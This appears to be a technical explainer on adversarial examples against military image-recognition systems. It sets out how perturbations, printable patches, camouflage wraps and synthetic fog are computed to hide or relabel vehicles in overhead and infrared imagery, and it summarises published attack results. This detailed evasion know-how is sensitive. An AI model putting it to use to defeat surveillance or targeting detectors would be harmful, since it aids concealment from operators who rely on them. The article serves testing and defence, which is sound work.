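# Adversarial attacks on image-recognition systems: what they look like in operational imagery and how to test for them before fielding

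## What is an adversarial example, and what does a perception system do with an image?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The alteration is called a perturbation. In image recognition, it can be faint noise over the whole picture or a conspicuous pattern in one part. Spam filters were vulnerable to adversarial examples by 2004. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), two research groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks in 2013.

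Two images that look the same to a person can get entirely different labels from a network. In a paper for NATO, researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) give the example of a photograph that a network labels "cat". After a change so faint that a person would hardly notice it, the network labels the photograph "ostrich". *Adversarial Machine Learning*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, gives a similar example in which a school bus is labelled "ostrich".

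The cat example is notional, so it illustrates what could happen but leaves a good deal unproved. An empirical result would include the model, the dataset, the number of images attacked, and the share on which the attack worked. The example also assumes that the attacker can edit the file after the camera has recorded it, and it involves a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image. A system that searches satellite or drone imagery for vehicles is usually a detector, which draws boxes around objects and labels each one, and the network is only one stage in a longer processing chain.

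### From the sensor to the analyst

Suppose that a satellite or a drone photographs an airfield, and that the task is to find the aircraft on the apron.

The sensor may be electro-optical, which means that it records light, mostly sunlight reflected from the scene. Cloud blocks it, and so does darkness unless the camera has a thermal band. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud. It sends out microwave pulses as it moves and records the echoes along the flight path. A processor then combines the echoes as though one very long antenna had received them, which gives far finer detail than the real antenna could. The brightness of each pixel depends on how strongly that bit of ground returns microwaves to the antenna, so metal corners are bright and calm water is nearly black. Vassilev and colleagues classify SAR as image data, along with infrared and laser scanning. That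 is reasonable for attacks on the finished file, since the network receives an array of numbers either way, but attacks on the scene are very different because the colours of ordinary paint and print have little effect on the echoes.

Ground sample distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 30 centimetres, a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide takes up about 15 by 6 pixels. At one metre, it takes up about eight pixels in total. A one-metre square painted on its roof takes up about eleven pixels at 30 centimetres and one pixel at one metre, which limits what an attacker can draw there.

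Pre-processing software then corrects the image's geometry, rescales its brightness (a sensor may record thousands of grey levels where the network expects 256), and often compresses the file. It also cuts the scene into tiles, because a satellite scene is much bigger than the input a network accepts. A scene 20,000 pixels square makes 400 tiles of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Rescaling and compression change pixel values, so they may alter a faint perturbation unless the attacker adds it after this stage.

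The network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them. Training sets the parameters from labelled examples, and they normally stay fixed when the network is in use. For each tile, a detector produces a list of candidate boxes, often thousands, each with a position and a score for every class of object. Some detectors also give each box an objectness score, which measures confidence that the box contains any object.

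The system then discards every box that scores below a confidence threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, an aircraft that scores 0.51 appears on the screen and one that scores 0.49 does not. An attacker can therefore hide an aircraft by pushing its score just below the threshold, but has to do this for every candidate box around it. Vassilev and colleagues say detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because the attacker faces many boxes at different scales.

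Several boxes usually remain around the same object. Software removes the duplicates through non-maximum suppression. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the best box that remains. Engineers measure overlap as intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes are each 10 pixels square and one is 5 pixels to the right of the other, they share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so the overlap is 0.33.

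If the imagery is video, a tracker links the boxes from frame to frame. Many trackers keep tracking an object for a few frames after the last detection, so an attack that works in one frame out of ten may change nothing the operator notices. A single satellite image has no other frames to make up for a missed detection.

The human analyst comes last. The cat would not fool her if she opened the picture. But if she opens only the tiles where the detector found something, she never sees the aircraft it missed. How much an attack matters therefore depends on how the analyst and detector share the work, as well as on the network. In the US National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter of a study of AI testing for the Air Force, the committee judges a system in use by how well the human team performs its tasks with it. One basic measure of success is whether the person and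 machine together do better than the person alone, the machine alone, or the previous version of the pair.

### How testers score a detector

Testers compare the detector's boxes with ground truth, normally boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps a true box by some minimum, often 0.5. This rule is harsher on small objects, which are common in overhead imagery. A box 2 pixels too far to one side has an overlap of 0.96 if the object is 100 pixels square, but only 0.67 if the object is 10 pixels square.

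Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If there are 100 aircraft and the system draws 90 boxes, 80 of them correct, then precision is 89% and recall is 80%. With a higher confidence threshold, the system might draw only 62 boxes, 60 of them correct, which raises precision to 97% but lowers recall to 60%. The better setting depends on whether a missed aircraft or a false alarm is worse.

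Accuracy, the fraction of all outputs that are right, is a poor guide when the objects of interest are rare. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a model that always predicts "no terrorist attack", which is right 99.99999% of the time but useless. Accuracy can mislead in the same way on satellite scenes, where most of the ground is empty.

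Mean average precision (mAP) measures a detector's performance without requiring the tester to choose a single confidence threshold. For each class of object, the tester lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve, which is the average precision. mAP is the mean of these areas over all classes (some versions also average over several minimum overlaps). It is a single number between 0 and 1, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. It is less useful for studying attacks, because missed aircraft and large numbers of false boxes can lower it by the same amount.

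### The vocabulary of attacks

Let x be the image, y the correct output, f the model and δ the perturbation. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if f(x + δ) ≠ y and δ stays within the attacker's limits. In the cat example, each pixel may change only slightly. For an adversarial patch, a visible pattern that an attacker computes to mislead a model, the limit is on area. Pixels may change only inside one region, but there they may change by as much as the printer can reproduce.

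The NIST glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Some descriptions also require the altered image to look like the original. The broader NIST definition suits overhead imagery better, because a pattern on a hangar roof can work on a detector even if people on the ground notice it. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses a specific wrong answer in advance, such as "ostrich", and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

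A digital attack edits the image file or the data stream, whereas a physical attack changes the scene before the sensor records it, so different people have to stop them. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), from the same Air Force study, calls strong cyber defence the first line against many, "probably most", adversarial attacks, since an intruder needs access to reach the data or the model. But an adversary who uses camouflage or deception in the scene needs no such access. The sensor records the perturbation as part of the image, and even a perfectly secure network will process it. Vassilev and colleagues list several early physical attacks, including printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition and black and white stickers that misled a road-sign classifier. Both attacks were demonstrated empirically, but at much closer range than a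 satellite's.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, while in a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to its internals and can at most submit images and see the outputs. Many cases fall in between, such as an attacker who knows the type of network but not its parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption for a military system, but testers use it because it comes closest to the worst case. An outsider can also use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, computing the attack on it, and trying that attack on the real model. This often works, though researchers only partly understand why. Models trained separately for the same task do tend to draw similar boundaries between classes.

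### Evasion and poisoning

All the attacks described so far happen while the system is in use, after the model has been trained. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion, which is the subject here. They distinguish it from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training by adding doctored images or labels or by tampering with the model itself, and from the theft of private information from a model.

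An adversarial patch on a vehicle's roof is easy to confuse with a backdoor trigger, because the two could look much alike from above. In a backdoor attack, someone poisons the training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears, such as a small white square, and then gives the output the attacker wants. A trigger works only if someone has already tampered with the data or the model, whereas a patch exploits a weakness that ordinary training left in the model.

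*Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021), also from APL, describes inserting a backdoor into a common object detector and, separately, developing a method for evaluating patch attacks and the factors behind their success. Neither kind of test replaces the other, since a detector that resists every patch in a trial may still contain a backdoor. The National Academies committee considers it intractable to test for all possible triggers.

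### Why an attack is not an ordinary error

A detector trained without images of snow will do badly on a snow-covered airfield. This is an ordinary error, and a tester can estimate how often it happens by collecting snowy images and counting the mistakes. The estimate holds for later images as long as they resemble the collected ones.

This reasoning fails when an opponent chooses the input. The ordinary error rate is the share of images x for which f(x) ≠ y. The error rate under attack is the share for which f(x + δ) ≠ y for *at least one* permitted δ. The second rate can never be lower than the first, because δ = 0 is permitted, but the first rate does not determine how much higher the second is. A classifier that gets 990 of 1,000 past images right scores 99% whether permitted perturbations can make it misclassify ten of those 990 or all of them.

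Testers of physical systems can usually assume that behaviour changes smoothly. They measure an aircraft at a few speeds and altitudes and interpolate between them, and physics lets them predict where behaviour will change abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns that no such theory exists for most machine learning. Failures can occur anywhere within the operating envelope, not just at its edge, so a test plan that samples a grid of conditions and interpolates will tend to make the system look more predictable than it is. The department therefore characterises average and worst-case performance separately, and looks for the worst case with sequential red-teaming, in which testers play the opponent and use each result to choose the next attempt.

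This work is split between developmental and operational military testing. Developmental testing runs alongside design and engineering. It measures the performance of a component or system, finds defects while there is still time to fix them, and informs the people who manage the programme. Operational testing checks whether the system does its job in realistic conditions with the people who will use it. For weapon systems with autonomous functions, US policy includes possible adversary action among those conditions. The National Academies committee thinks that developmental tests on held-out data, meaning images kept back from training, can expose an attack that lowers general performance below the required level, and that operational tests can reveal the effects of the environment. Both can miss an evasion attack, because the scores won't change unless someone has put perturbed images in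 the held-out set or a patch on the range. The committee therefore wants testers to work closely with red teams that look for such attacks.

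## How is an adversarial perturbation computed?

Most methods of computing an adversarial perturbation use the same mathematics as the network's training. Training aims to lower the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct answer. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. At each training step, software calculates the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then shifts every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

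An attacker keeps the network's parameters fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for all of them. The attacker then changes the values in the direction that raises the loss.

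The first attacks on neural networks date from 2013. According to the NIST taxonomy, Szegedy and colleagues used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label. This was reliable but took a lot of computation, and a method that needed much less appeared a year later.

### One step, then many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

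x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label and ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every value moves up or down by the same amount ε. Researchers usually rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so ε = 2/255 means two grey levels. At ε = 0.25, handwritten digits are still easy for a person to read, but one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also describes targeted attacks, in which the attacker instead raises the probability of a chosen label. The step then goes down the gradient of the loss for that label.

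The gradient describes the loss only close to the original image, and a single large step may overshoot. Kurakin and colleagues therefore repeated the sign step in smaller increments. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this iterated form, projected gradient descent (PGD), in detail:

x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(x(t), y))]

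The step size α is smaller than ε, and the software recalculates the gradient after every step. The projection Π moves any value outside the allowed set to the nearest allowed value. If ε is 8/255 and α is 2/255, a value that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so if a step takes it to 110, the projection returns it to 108. The software also keeps every value between 0 and 255.

The attacker usually starts from a random point inside the allowed set and may restart several times, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran about 100,000 restarts on two small-image datasets and found peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist. If PGD fails on an image, that is good evidence that other gradient attacks would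 fail too, but a successful perturbation could still exist.

### Measuring the size of a change

Defining the allowed set requires a measure of the perturbation's size. The most common measure is the largest change to any one value, written ‖δ‖∞. The main alternative is the Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The two limits allow different changes to an image. If all 150,528 values change by 2/255, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is 3.04. Under a Euclidean limit of 3.04, an attacker could instead take nine values from zero to full brightness, leaving a few conspicuous specks. A limit of 2/255 on the largest change would rule that out. The steps also differ. For the Euclidean version, *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) gives a rule that divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs,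 so the values with the steepest slopes change most.

Neither number measures what a person would notice, so researchers often choose the limit by eye. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, attacked a detector of military and civilian vehicles in infrared video (*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, 2024). They tried limits from 4/255 to 11/255. The detector's mAP was 0.59 without an attack, 0.39 at 4/255 and 0.03 at 8/255. They found the pattern more visible from 9/255 upwards and chose 8/255, though they thought trained operators might still spot it.

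### Why random noise misses the weakness

A change of two grey levels can matter because its effects add up across the image. Suppose a simple linear model multiplies each of the 150,528 values by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and labels the image "vehicle" if the total is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights lowers every value with a positive weight by 2/255 and raises every value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by less than 0.00001, but together they lower it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 = 1.18.

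Suppose a tester also changes every value by 2/255 but chooses the signs at random. Most of the effects cancel, so the typical movement in the score grows only with the square root of the number of values. It is √150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 = 0.003, about 388 times smaller than under the attack. An image that scores 0.6 falls to −0.58 under the attack and loses its label, but under random noise its score almost always stays between 0.59 and 0.61. For the noise to have a typical effect of 1.18, each value would have to change by 776 grey levels, which is impossible because there are only 256.

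The factor of 388 is the square root of the number of values, so it grows with the image. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, it would be only 28. It also assumes equal weights, the best case for the attacker. If the weights followed a bell curve around zero, the factor would be about 310 instead of 388.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this accumulation of small changes is the main reason adversarial examples exist. They tested the idea on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, whose error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25. The explanation fits deep networks less well. Many of them consist of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses significantly more pieces than a path in a random direction. That contradicts the assumption that the network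 is linear around the image. The example therefore shows how tiny changes can add up, but it is no reason to expect the factor of 388 in a real detector.

In practice, computed changes reduce accuracy far more than random ones. Van Lier and colleagues compared their perturbation with uniform random noise under the same 8/255 limit. The computed pattern reduced mAP by 88.6% on average, and the random noise reduced it by 0.85%. Shuffling the values of the computed pattern, which keeps the same set of changes but destroys their arrangement, lowered the reduction to 16%.

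Adding random noise to test images is nearly useless as a test for adversarial weakness, though it is a reasonable way to study a noisy sensor. A detector can pass a noise test and still fail almost completely against a computed pattern of the same size. Training on noise does not help much either. Networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM images, about as many as the network trained without noise.

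### One perturbation for many images

PGD as described so far computes a new perturbation for every image, which is practical for a tester working with stored images. An attacker with access to a live video stream would need the model and enough computing power to perturb each frame as it arrives. A universal perturbation removes this need because the attacker computes one pattern in advance and adds it to every frame.

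*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that builds a single pattern to change the labels of many images. It goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on to the next image. Otherwise it finds the smallest addition to the pattern that would change the label, makes that addition, and projects the pattern back within the size limit. It repeats the pass until the pattern works on a large enough share of the set.

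Patterns computed from 10,000 photographs, with a limit of 10 grey levels, changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network. These figures include images that the network had already misclassified. A pattern computed on one network also worked on others, but less often. The pattern that transferred best changed 78% of labels on its own network and 54% to 74% on five others.

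A more direct method is to run PGD on a single shared pattern while drawing different images from a training set. Van Lier and colleagues did this with video frames. A pattern they computed from vehicles at 1,500 metres cut mAP by 88.6% at seven other distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres. A second pattern, computed from two types of vehicle, cut mAP by 97% on the other seven types. The daytime infrared pattern was much less effective with a different camera, cutting mAP by only 29% on visible-light video with a detector trained for that video.

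### The objective for a printed patch

A patch on a car roof has to work in many pictures too, but the attacker can't control the final pixel values because the printer changes the colours, the car may face any direction, and the light varies. So the attacker includes these variations in the objective, which is the quantity that the software minimises.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, computed patches to hide cars from YOLOv3, a detector that gives every candidate box an objectness score. For a patch P on a training image, their objective is:

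max S + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P)

S is the set of objectness scores the detector produces for the patched image, and max S is the highest of them. If the highest score is below the detection threshold, all the others are too, so the detector no longer reports the car. At each step, the gradient comes only from the highest-scoring box. When that box's score falls below another's, the optimiser starts lowering the other score.

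The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The software measures the distance from each patch pixel's colour to the nearest colour in a list of printable ones, then adds up the distances. Without this term, the optimiser could produce a patch that depends on a vivid green that prints as a dull one.

Total variation (TV) penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels, which cameras have difficulty capturing. A plain patch scores zero, while a fine black and white chequerboard scores very high. Woo and Lee's roof patch is 200 by 160 pixels, printed at 1,189 by 841 millimetres, so each patch pixel is about 6 millimetres wide. A pixel in a sharp satellite image covers 30 centimetres. The penalty favours broader areas of colour, which are more likely to survive the resulting blur. Too large a penalty would leave the optimiser little freedom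 to make an effective pattern, so Woo and Lee chose 2.5 as a compromise between attack strength and a less unnatural appearance.

Each time the optimiser applies the patch, it picks a random scale, rotation, brightness and contrast, pastes the altered patch onto the cars in a training image, and runs the detector. It adjusts the patch to lower the average of the objective over many images and random settings. A pattern that works only at one exact angle gets a poor average, so the optimiser moves away from it. Athalye and colleagues introduced this technique in 2017 under the name expectation over transformation.

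The tester has to choose the range of each transformation. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), whose method Woo and Lee closely follow, Du, Chen and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, varied its brightness by up to 0.1 on the 0–1 scale, multiplied its contrast by 0.8 to 1.2, and added random noise of up to 0.1 to stand in for imperfect printing. The gradient flows back through the detector and these transformations to the patch pixels, which are the only values the optimization changes.

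The three-part objective comes from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), which describes patches that hide people from a detector. It takes its printability and smoothness terms from earlier work on eyeglass frames. For hiding aircraft, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) replaces the highest objectness score with the mean over all detected objects. This makes the optimiser lower the scores of all the aircraft at once, but the mean can overstate how well the patch works. If ten aircraft each score 0.9 and a patch reduces nine of them to 0.1, the mean drops to 0.18 even though the detector still finds the tenth.

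### Hiding, inventing and relabelling

An attacker can cause a different error by changing the objective. To hide vehicles, Van Lier and colleagues computed the detector's training loss with an empty list of objects as the correct answer. They then changed the pixels to lower this loss while keeping the detector fixed.

To invent objects, an attacker raises the objectness scores of boxes that contain only background, or lowers the training loss computed against a list of labels that includes extra objects. To relabel an object, the attacker preserves its box and high objectness score while raising the probability of the wrong class. Inventing an aircraft requires only one box above the threshold, whereas hiding one requires suppressing every box that would detect it. Relabelling is the most constrained, because the detector must still find the object.

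The objective also has to suit the detector. If the detector has no objectness score, the attacker must lower the class scores instead. The 2019 person-hiding experiments produced visibly different patches even on one detector, depending on whether the optimiser minimised the objectness score, the class score or both. A tester who uses a published objective on a different type of detector may therefore get a weak attack and wrongly conclude that the detector is robust.

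### Attacks without access to the model

All of these methods need gradients, which a black-box attacker cannot calculate directly. One solution is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and then uses it against the real system. The attacker can send images to the real system, record its outputs and train the substitute to reproduce them. An attacker who cannot query the system can instead collect similar imagery and train several substitutes. A perturbation that fools several different models is more likely to exploit something they share with the target. Adding momentum, which carries part of each previous step into the next, can also improve transfer.

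The other solution is to query the real system repeatedly. If it returns confidence scores, the attacker can add a small change u to the image, subtract the same change from the original, and estimate the slope of the loss as [L(x + u) − L(x − u)] divided by twice the length of u. Doing this separately for each value in a 224 × 224 color image would take 301,056 queries for a single gradient. Practical methods use fewer queries by changing many values together in random directions, or by searching without a gradient.

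If the system returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that already gets the wrong answer and move it gradually towards the original. Whenever a step would restore the right answer, the attacker rejects it and tries another. The image ends up close to the original but just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. NIST reports that recent query attacks on classifiers typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. That is few for a public web service, but outsiders cannot run this attack on a military system that never shows them its output.

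### What testers run in 2025 and 2026

The basic methods are still in use. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences, and Woo and Lee's 2026 patch objective has the same three terms as the one from 2019. FGSM is now mostly a quick check. The 2025 NIST taxonomy also lists the Carlini-Wagner attack, which includes the size of the perturbation in its objective. It is useful for finding how small a change can fool the model, whereas PGD searches for the most damaging change within a fixed limit.

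Many teams also run AutoAttack, a fixed sequence from 2020 of three gradient-based attacks and one query-based attack. It can lower accuracy much more than a single method does. In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) attacked classifiers of overhead imagery with full knowledge of the models. They could rank the classifiers under FGSM and under ten-step PGD, though the order differed. They could not rank them under AutoAttack, because every classifier's accuracy was below 0.05%.

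A standard attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. If the processing chain rounds or compresses the image before the network receives it, the gradient through that stage may be zero or meaningless, so PGD can't use it to choose how to change the image. An adaptive attack avoids this by running the real stage on the forward pass and substituting a smooth approximation on the backward pass. NIST wants testers to evaluate defences against strong adaptive attacks of this kind because researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had passed weaker tests.

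## What do adversarial examples look like in satellite, drone and radar imagery?

An attacked image may look normal to an analyst, or it may show a brightly colored square on a roof, a bank of fog, or a few very bright points in a radar scene. The appearance depends largely on whether the attacker altered the image file or the physical scene. Adding faint noise across a whole frame requires access to the file, whereas patches, paint and reflectors can be placed in the scene.

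### Why the view from above matters

Much of the early research used close-range photographs of everyday objects. In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) extended this research to visible-light satellite images. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so. They listed several ways the change of viewpoint affects an attacker.

Scale affects what a physical attack looks like in overhead imagery. A single image from the IKONOS satellite could span 11.3 kilometres, with pixels smaller than a metre. Nobody can repaint that much ground, so a practical physical attack must be limited to a few modest areas. The objects in the image are also small. In a drone image with 1-centimetre pixels, Woo and Lee's roof patch covers about 119 by 84 pixels, and an analyst would see a colourful pattern. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, the patch covers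 about 4 by 3 pixels, and the analyst would see a discoloured roof.

Satellite images are also geolocated, so each pixel has a latitude and longitude. The file usually records the time, the position of the sun and the ground sample distance. An attacker can use this information to work out how large a pattern will appear. An analyst can use it to find older images of the same spot and notice that a roof has changed. The satellite often returns within days, and by then the crops, shadows or snow may look different. A painted pattern has to work in every new image despite these changes, while an attacker who edits the image files can compute a new perturbation for each one.

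Many satellites record more bands than red, green and blue. A patch that matches grass in those three may not match it in the near infrared, where healthy vegetation is very bright and most green paint is not. Czaja and colleagues note that the available materials limit which combinations of band values a physical attack can produce. An attacker who edits the image file can set any values, but if she changes only the visible bands, the others will still show the original scene.

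Haze lowers contrast and shifts colours before the light reaches the sensor, and the processing chain then resizes and compresses the image. These changes weaken fine patterns most. If software halves an image's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels, a chequerboard of +8 and −8 grey levels averages to zero, while a broad area of +8 keeps its full strength. Resizing also changes how many pixels a patch covers. The classifier that Czaja and colleagues attacked receives every scene at 229 by 229 pixels, whatever its size on the ground. A patch 50 metres wide would span about 115 pixels in a scene 100 metres across, but only 23 in one 500 metres across.

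### Faint noise over the whole frame

Faint noise looks like slight grain, if it is visible at all. Van Lier and colleagues call the 8/255 pattern in their infrared frames "not very noticeable". They also print the pattern alone, stretched to full contrast, which makes it about 16 times stronger than in the attacked frame.

An analyst can also make a pattern easier to see by stretching the contrast. If a shadow spans 64 grey levels and she stretches it over the full 256, a pattern that varied by 8 levels will vary by 32. Smooth surfaces such as water or tarmac are good places to look because they have little texture to hide the pattern.

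The TNO team used a public set of videos of seven military vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, plus a pickup truck and an SUV. Each vehicle drove around a circle 100 metres across at about 16 km/h, so the camera saw it from every side. The videos cover distances from 1,000 to 5,000 metres in steps of 500, and the team used those up to 4,500. The daytime videos are in visible light and in mid-wave infrared, which records mainly the heat objects give off, and the night videos are in infrared. The vehicles appear side-on, as they would to a camera near the ground, so the results apply only indirectly to satellite images.

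The effect of the pattern computed at 1,500 metres varied across the other distances. At 1,000 metres, mAP fell from 0.86 to 0.09. The attack was weakest at 2,500 metres, where mAP fell from 0.69 to 0.15. At 4,500 metres the reduction was 100%, but the detector's mAP was only 0.10 without the attack. The paper's abstract gives a median reduction above 95% for the other distances, but the median of the seven published values is about 90%.

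The detector had trained on frames from the same videos, so even its scores without an attack are probably higher than they would be on new footage. The unseen vehicles in the test drove the same circuit as the BMP-2 and the SUV that the team had used to compute the pattern, and there was no rain or haze. The result is good evidence that one pattern can hide many vehicles, but weaker evidence that the pattern would work over a different landscape.

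Van Lier and colleagues trained a separate detector for each type of video and computed a pattern against each detector. They then tried each pattern on the other two detectors. The table gives the average percentage reduction in mAP.

| Pattern computed on | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible light, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97 | 39 | 29 |
| Infrared, night | 42 | 87 | 18 |
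| Visible light, day | 7 | 2 | 75 |

A pattern computed for the wrong camera therefore loses most of its effect. But the experiment can't show how much of the loss comes from the camera, because the detector changed too. A test with one detector trained on all three types of video would separate the two causes.

The noise may leave traces that are easier to find than the grain itself. It adds fine detail that a camera's optics would normally blur away, so a losslessly compressed frame may take up more space than usual. The detail may also show up in a Fourier transform, which separates an image into coarse and fine patterns. Because this attack hides every object, van Lier and colleagues also expect an operator to become suspicious if ordinary cars and people vanish from the detector's display along with the tanks.

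### Patterned patches on or beside an object

A patch is much easier to see if it covers enough pixels. In drone imagery it usually looks like a poster of clashing colours with no recognisable subject. It may lie on a car's roof or on the ground next to the car. Du and colleagues printed patches for both positions, and say that light, weather, season and distance make attacks on aerial imagery difficult.

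Czaja and colleagues digitally added much larger patches to satellite images. Each patch was an opaque square, 30, 40 or 50 metres wide, in the centre of the scene. It was made of flat coloured tiles, each representing half a metre of ground. The target was a classifier that assigns a scene to one of 63 types of land use or building, and the attacker had full knowledge of it. The optimisation penalised departures from the original scene's colours and strong edges. In one example, a patch over a place of worship makes the classifier label it "hospital" and partly follows the building's outline and shadow. The researchers thought the overall effect reasonably subtle.

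They wanted each patch to work every time the satellite returned. They chose 66 places with at least eight usable images each, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. They computed patches from either the first image of a place or the first four. The software used each image's ground sample distance to draw the patch at the right size. The table shows how often the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

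| Width of the square | Computed from one image | Computed from four images |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | 11.9% | 31.3% |
| 40 metres | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| 50 metres | 19.2% | 53.1% |

Attacks succeeded more often when the patch filled more pixels. The improvement from computing the patch on four images instead of one is harder to interpret, because the rates cover the whole sequence, including the images used to compute the patch. In a sequence of eight, one image is 12.5% and four are 50%, and these figures are close to several of the rates in the table. The patches may therefore have worked mainly on images the attacker already had, so a tester who repeats the experiment should score the later images separately.

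A patch's effect can be fragile. One patch made the classifier label a helipad "office building", which was wrong but not the label the attacker wanted. The same patch had no effect in the next image of the helipad, which looked very similar. The two images did not line up exactly, so the patch had shifted slightly.

With the largest patch and four images, the classifier gave a wrong label 67.3% of the time. A plain grey square 50 metres wide would also cause some errors, since it covers much of the building. Czaja and colleagues did not test such a patch, so the 53.1% rate at which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label is better evidence that the pattern itself matters. They also selected easy viewing conditions, with the camera less than 30 degrees from vertical, a high sun, and cloud over less than 20% of the scene.

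### Patterns that pass for camouflage or weather

An attacker who expects people to look at the image can disguise the perturbation as something ordinary, such as camouflage on a vehicle. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) considers patterns that could be printed on a vinyl wrap, as well as changes to the vehicle's shape. It limits the attacks to changes that are cheap, easy to install and don't make the vehicle hard to operate. The restricted attacks succeeded less often than unrestricted ones. From above, the wrap would look to an analyst like patterned paint, which military vehicles often have.

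Adversarial changes can also look like natural fog. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe FogFool, an attack that adds computer-generated fog to satellite and aerial images. They criticise earlier weather attacks for leaving visible noise or artificial shapes such as circles and triangles. FogFool starts by adding together six layers of Perlin noise, a smooth random texture that film and game artists use for clouds and smoke. Each layer has half the strength of the previous one and detail twice as fine, so the fog has both broad banks and small wisps.

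The software whitens this texture slightly and blends it with the image. At the default setting, each pixel becomes 60% fog and 40% original scene. The software then runs 20 gradient steps to make the classifier fail, changing only the fog and smoothing it after each step.

The fog changes the image far more than the limits on faint noise allow. It brightens a black pixel by 31 to 153 grey levels, and two points in the scene that differed by 100 levels differ by only 40 under equally thick fog. Most of this change is ordinary fog, however. Each gradient step changes the fog texture by one level, and blending the fog into the image roughly halves that change. Ignoring smoothing, 20 steps can move a pixel by at most 20 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 9.6 levels. The part of the fog that fools the classifier is therefore about as faint as TNO's noise, and an analyst would have great difficulty telling it from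 the harmless part.

Zhuang and colleagues tested FogFool on eight classifiers, using two public sets of overhead scenes. UC Merced has 21 categories, with 100 images of each and pixels about 30 centimetres wide. NWPU-RESISC45 has 45 categories, but they removed "cloud" because the attack adds fog, leaving 30,800 images. When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, FogFool changed the label of 96.8% of the correctly classified images in UC Merced and 99.96% of those in NWPU-RESISC45. Fog of the same density without the gradient steps, which serves the same purpose as a control patch, did much less harm, and most classifiers kept over 90% of their original accuracy.

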